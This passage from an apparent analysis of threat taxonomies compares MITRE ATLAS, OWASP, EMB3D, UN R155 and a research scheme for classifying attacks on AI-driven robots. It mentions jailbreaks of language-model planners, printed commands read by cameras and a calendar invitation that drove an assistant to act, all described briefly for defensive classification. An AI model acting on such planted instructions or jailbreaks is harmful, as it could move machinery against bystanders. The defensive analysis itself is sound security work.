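ATLAS lists 37 mitigations and sorts them into policy, AI techniques and cybersecurity techniques. Several suit robots well. One is to give an AI agent only the permissions it needs, which would have removed the function that let the Go2's language model switch off obstacle avoidance.

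No ATLAS mitigation covers speed limits, force limits or hardware emergency stops. A robot maker who chose defences only from ATLAS might therefore spend the whole security budget on models and networks and leave the motors unrestricted.

MITRE also leaves out the physical drawbacks of some of its advice. It suggests that developers consider running a model in the cloud instead of on the device, to give attackers less access to it. That is sound advice for a phone app, but a robot that depends on the cloud has to cope with delayed responses and jamming.

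Keeping the model on board is also risky because someone who buys the robot may be able to extract the model and take their time designing attacks on it. A maker could run slow planning in the cloud and collision avoidance on the robot.

AI Red Team, which MITRE added to ATLAS in July 2026, is the entry that fits robots best. It covers authorised attacks on a company's own system. Its guidance is to draw the system's trust boundaries first, consider physical as well as digital routes, and include safety among the effects measured. A test that followed this guidance would probably find many of the threats that ATLAS's techniques leave out.

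### The same kind of signal under different codes

A taxonomy is useful for comparing attacks only if different people give the same attack the same code. The April 2026 threat model shows how hard this is for attacks on sensors. It labels several kinds of interference with a robot's sensors with codes from two catalogues. The last column uses Liu and colleagues' rule, which classifies an attack by the first trust boundary it breaks.

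| Attack | Code in the threat model | Surface under the first-boundary rule |
|---|---|---|
| False lidar points | Manual Modification (ATLAS) | Sensors |
| Sound that misleads a motion sensor | Manual Modification (ATLAS) | Sensors |
| False satellite signals | Altering data in transit (ATT&CK) | Sensors |
| Camera blinding and sensor jamming | Endpoint denial of service (ATT&CK) | Sensors |
| Deceptive sign | Physical Environment Access; Manual Modification (ATLAS) | Physical scene, if the robot reads the sign correctly |

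The Manual Modification category fits false lidar points poorly. MITRE describes an attacker who edits data by hand, using knowledge of the target model and trial and error to change the parts the model seems to rely on. Someone who injects the complete outline of a car needs no such knowledge. The category fits attacks on the motion sensor even less well, because the software that adds up rates of turn may contain no learned model.

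The ATT&CK code is defensible for satellite spoofing, because the signal is data in transit and the attacker replaces it. But the threat model uses the same code for a changed speed command on the wireless link, a false map and a falsified status report. A robot maker can protect its own wireless link with authentication, but it can't add a signature to a satellite's broadcast. Anyone who looked up defences by code would get the same advice for both.

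The split also distorts any count of attacks. Someone who searched this threat model for ATLAS codes would find the false lidar points but miss the false satellite position, although both can send a robot off course in the same way.

Language attacks were easier to classify. The researchers filed robot jailbreaks under LLM Jailbreak, and text placed in front of a camera under both ATLAS's Indirect technique and the matching entry in another catalogue. These choices agree with the direct fits in the opening table. MITRE wrote the ATLAS entries for language models, which robots often use as planners.

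The first-boundary rule puts the first four attacks in one group, which is tidier, but applying it still takes judgement. Under the rule, satellite spoofing belongs with sensor attacks, because the false signal corrupts the receiver's reading before it affects the position estimate. An analyst in a hurry might instead put it under Liu and colleagues' separate surface for a robot's stored estimate of its surroundings, because that surface has "localization" in its name. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such decisions are hardest for VLAs, which combine perception, reasoning and action in one network.

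### Case studies from the world of screens

ATLAS's definitions are broad enough to include robots. In one entry, MITRE writes that an attacker's target may be an edge device such as a sensor platform. Another entry describes an attacker who tests an attack on one copy of a model and then uses it against many devices. Someone might use this method to prepare an adversarial sticker for a fleet of delivery robots.

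None of the first 31 ATLAS case studies, numbered AML.CS0000 to AML.CS0030, targets a robot, drone or vehicle. They concern software such as malware detectors, email filters, chatbots, translation services, cloud accounts and face recognition. A later case, the calendar invitation that opened windows through Gemini, ends in physical movement, but its target is a software assistant.

Two of the face-recognition cases resemble attacks on robot vision. In AML.CS0004, two people in China defeated the face check at a government tax office in Shanghai by hijacking the camera. They used the access to send invoices from a fake company and collected $77 million. In AML.CS0012, MITRE's testers attacked a commercial face-identification service in the physical world to make it misidentify someone in a way they had chosen.

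Both attackers deceived a face-recognition system, but at different points. A camera hijack replaces the picture on its way to the model. If the false picture showed the victim's real face, the model recognised it correctly, just as a lidar detector correctly reports a complete false car. A physical attack changes what is in front of the lens and leaves the camera and its connection alone.

To defend against a hijack, the software needs proof that the picture came from its own camera, and a better model might not help. A better model or a depth sensor could help against a disguise or a printed pattern. A robot maker faces the same two problems when someone replaces the video from a ceiling camera or puts a sticker on a sign.

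Neither case can show how an error grows once a machine moves, because a face check ends after one decision. In addition, the harm in the Shanghai case was financial, and ATLAS has a code for financial harm.

The shortage of robot cases also limits what a robot maker can learn from the maturity ratings in ATLAS. MITRE rates each technique "Feasible", "Demonstrated" or "Realized", the highest rating, which is for techniques seen in real attacks. Evade AI Model is rated "Realized" and Physical Environment Access is rated "Demonstrated", but the ratings cover AI systems of every kind. Fraud against a face check is enough for a "Realized" rating, so the rating for Evade AI Model doesn't show that criminals have put patches in front of robots.

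### What other catalogues add

**ATT&CK for industrial control systems** is MITRE's catalogue of attacks on the equipment that runs factories, power stations and similar sites. Its entry for unauthorised command messages describes the Go2's open topic and the Vision 60's unauthenticated control link much better than anything in ATLAS. Its list of impacts includes the loss of safety functions and damage to property. The catalogue is little help in classifying an adversarial patch or a poisoned demonstration, because it doesn't deal with learned models as such.

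**EMB3D**, also from MITRE, covers embedded devices, meaning computers built into other products. It maps a device's properties to the threats that follow from them. An engineer who notes that a product accepts firmware updates will find threats such as firmware from an unknown source. The Hypershell exoskeleton and the HOBOT window cleaner both accepted such firmware, and a designer could have used EMB3D to find the flaw before either product went on sale.

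The list of risks for language-model applications comes from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. Much of it describes weaknesses in the application rather than actions by an attacker. The April 2026 threat model uses two of its entries at the point where a plan becomes movement:

- *Improper Output Handling* applies when the server passes a plan to the robot without checking whether its speeds and waypoints are safe.
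- *Excessive Agency* applies when the robot carries out a skill that the mission never authorised.

Both name the designer's mistake, which makes them easier to act on than a code for the jailbreak that exploited it.

Unlike the others, including NIST's voluntary guidance, UN Regulation 155 has legal force. Countries that apply it require vehicle makers to show that they manage cybersecurity before a new type of vehicle can go on sale. An annex lists threats to servers, communication channels, software updates and the vehicle's own data and code, and gives false satellite-navigation messages as an example. The regulation covers road vehicles such as cars, lorries and buses, so a maker of pavement robots, drones or humanoids could use the list but wouldn't have to follow it.

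The fifth catalogue is a research proposal. Liu and colleagues divide a robot into five layers and 12 attack surfaces:

| Layer | Attack surface | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | Models, data and components | Poisoned demonstration |
| Incoming information | User's instructions | Jailbreak |
| | Context and memory | Instruction in a calendar entry |
| | Physical scene, correctly perceived | Printed command |
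| | Sensors and perception | False lidar points; patch |
| | Stored state, position and joint angles | Forged object position |
| Decisions | Reasoning and internal representations | Tampering with a model's internal reasoning |
| | Plans and goals | Substituted plan |
| | Actions, code and tools | Altered action tokens |
| Infrastructure | Middleware, network and cloud | Open ROS 2 topic |
| | Messages between robots | False report from another robot |
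| Execution | Motor control and availability | Forced stop |

This scheme covers the open topic and false lidar points, which NIST and MITRE ATLAS handle badly. It also separates printed commands from adversarial patches, since the two need different defences.

Some groups are still so broad that they include attacks with different remedies. False lidar points and patches share a surface, but a maker would change the lidar's pulses to stop the false points and retrain a model to resist the patches. Liu and colleagues therefore record the attacker's method in a separate field.

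The survey's counts show where a catalogue based on research papers would have few entries. Of the 58 attack records, 29 involve sensors and perception and 29 involve actions, code and tools, with some records counted under more than one surface. Only four cover stored state, and two cover context and memory. Liu and colleagues warn that the number of papers measures researchers' attention, not danger. Five of the 58 records come from work centred on infrastructure rather than AI models, while the public database of robot flaws lists hundreds of flaws.

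### Combining catalogues or building one for robots

The April 2026 threat model combines network attacks from ATT&CK, attacks on learned models from ATLAS and language attacks from the OWASP list, merging the entries that overlap. It lists threats of all three kinds on the wireless link between the server and the robot.

Combining existing catalogues has practical advantages, because each entry has a public identifier that other people can look up and established organisations keep the catalogues current. The maintainers of a small robot catalogue might not keep up with that work. For example, the July 2026 release of ATLAS renamed Poison Training Data as Training Data Poisoning and grouped poisoned datasets, models and tools under a new technique.

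Robots also share many of their weaknesses with other systems. The server that exposed Hookii's mowers had a default password, a fault familiar to any web company. The calendar attack worked on a software assistant, and a defence developed for assistants would probably also help a robot that reads delivery notes, but engineers who used only a catalogue of attacks on robots might never hear of it.

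Combining general catalogues still leaves gaps between them. The threat model paper concludes that each of its three sources covers one layer of the robot and that none captures how the layers interact. It describes a unified taxonomy as an open research problem. The paper's own coding supports this, since false signals to different sensors ended up in different catalogues.

A catalogue built for robots could put every false sensor signal in one category and list injury as an outcome. It would also need a definition of a robot. A car, a vacuum cleaner and a humanoid have different parts and safe states and fall under different laws, so one list might fit each of them only slightly better than ATLAS does.

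A compromise seems more practical, at least for now. Liu and colleagues describe an attack as

*A* = ⟨*B*₀, *M*, *P*, *E*⟩

where *B*₀ is the first boundary the attacker breaks, *M* is the method, *P* is the path through the robot and *E* is the final effect. An analyst could take *M* from whichever existing catalogue has the best entry and fill in the other three for the robot concerned. Here are three attacks that end in the same collision:

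| | Lidar flooding | Jailbreak | Open topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| First boundary (*B*₀) | Sensors | User's instructions | Middleware |
| Method (*M*) | Physical Environment Access (ATLAS) | LLM Jailbreak (ATLAS) | Unauthorised command message (ATT&CK for industrial control systems) |
| Path (*P*) | Obstacle missing from the map, then the planner, then the motors | Planner, then the motors | Motors |
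| Effect (*E*) | Robot hits a person | Robot hits a person | Robot hits a person |
| First repair | Protect the lidar or add another kind of sensor | Check plans before the robot acts on them | Authenticate messages |

A regulator counting injuries could search by effect, and an engineer looking for the fault could start from the boundary. The path lists the places where a later check might have stopped the attack, and in the case of the open topic there are hardly any.

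Even with separate fields, one analyst could classify a police force's name on an ordinary car as evasion and another could classify it as prompt injection. Before anyone builds a new catalogue, it would be worth having several analysts independently code the same set of robot attacks and comparing the results. The entries they disagree on most would be the ones to rewrite.
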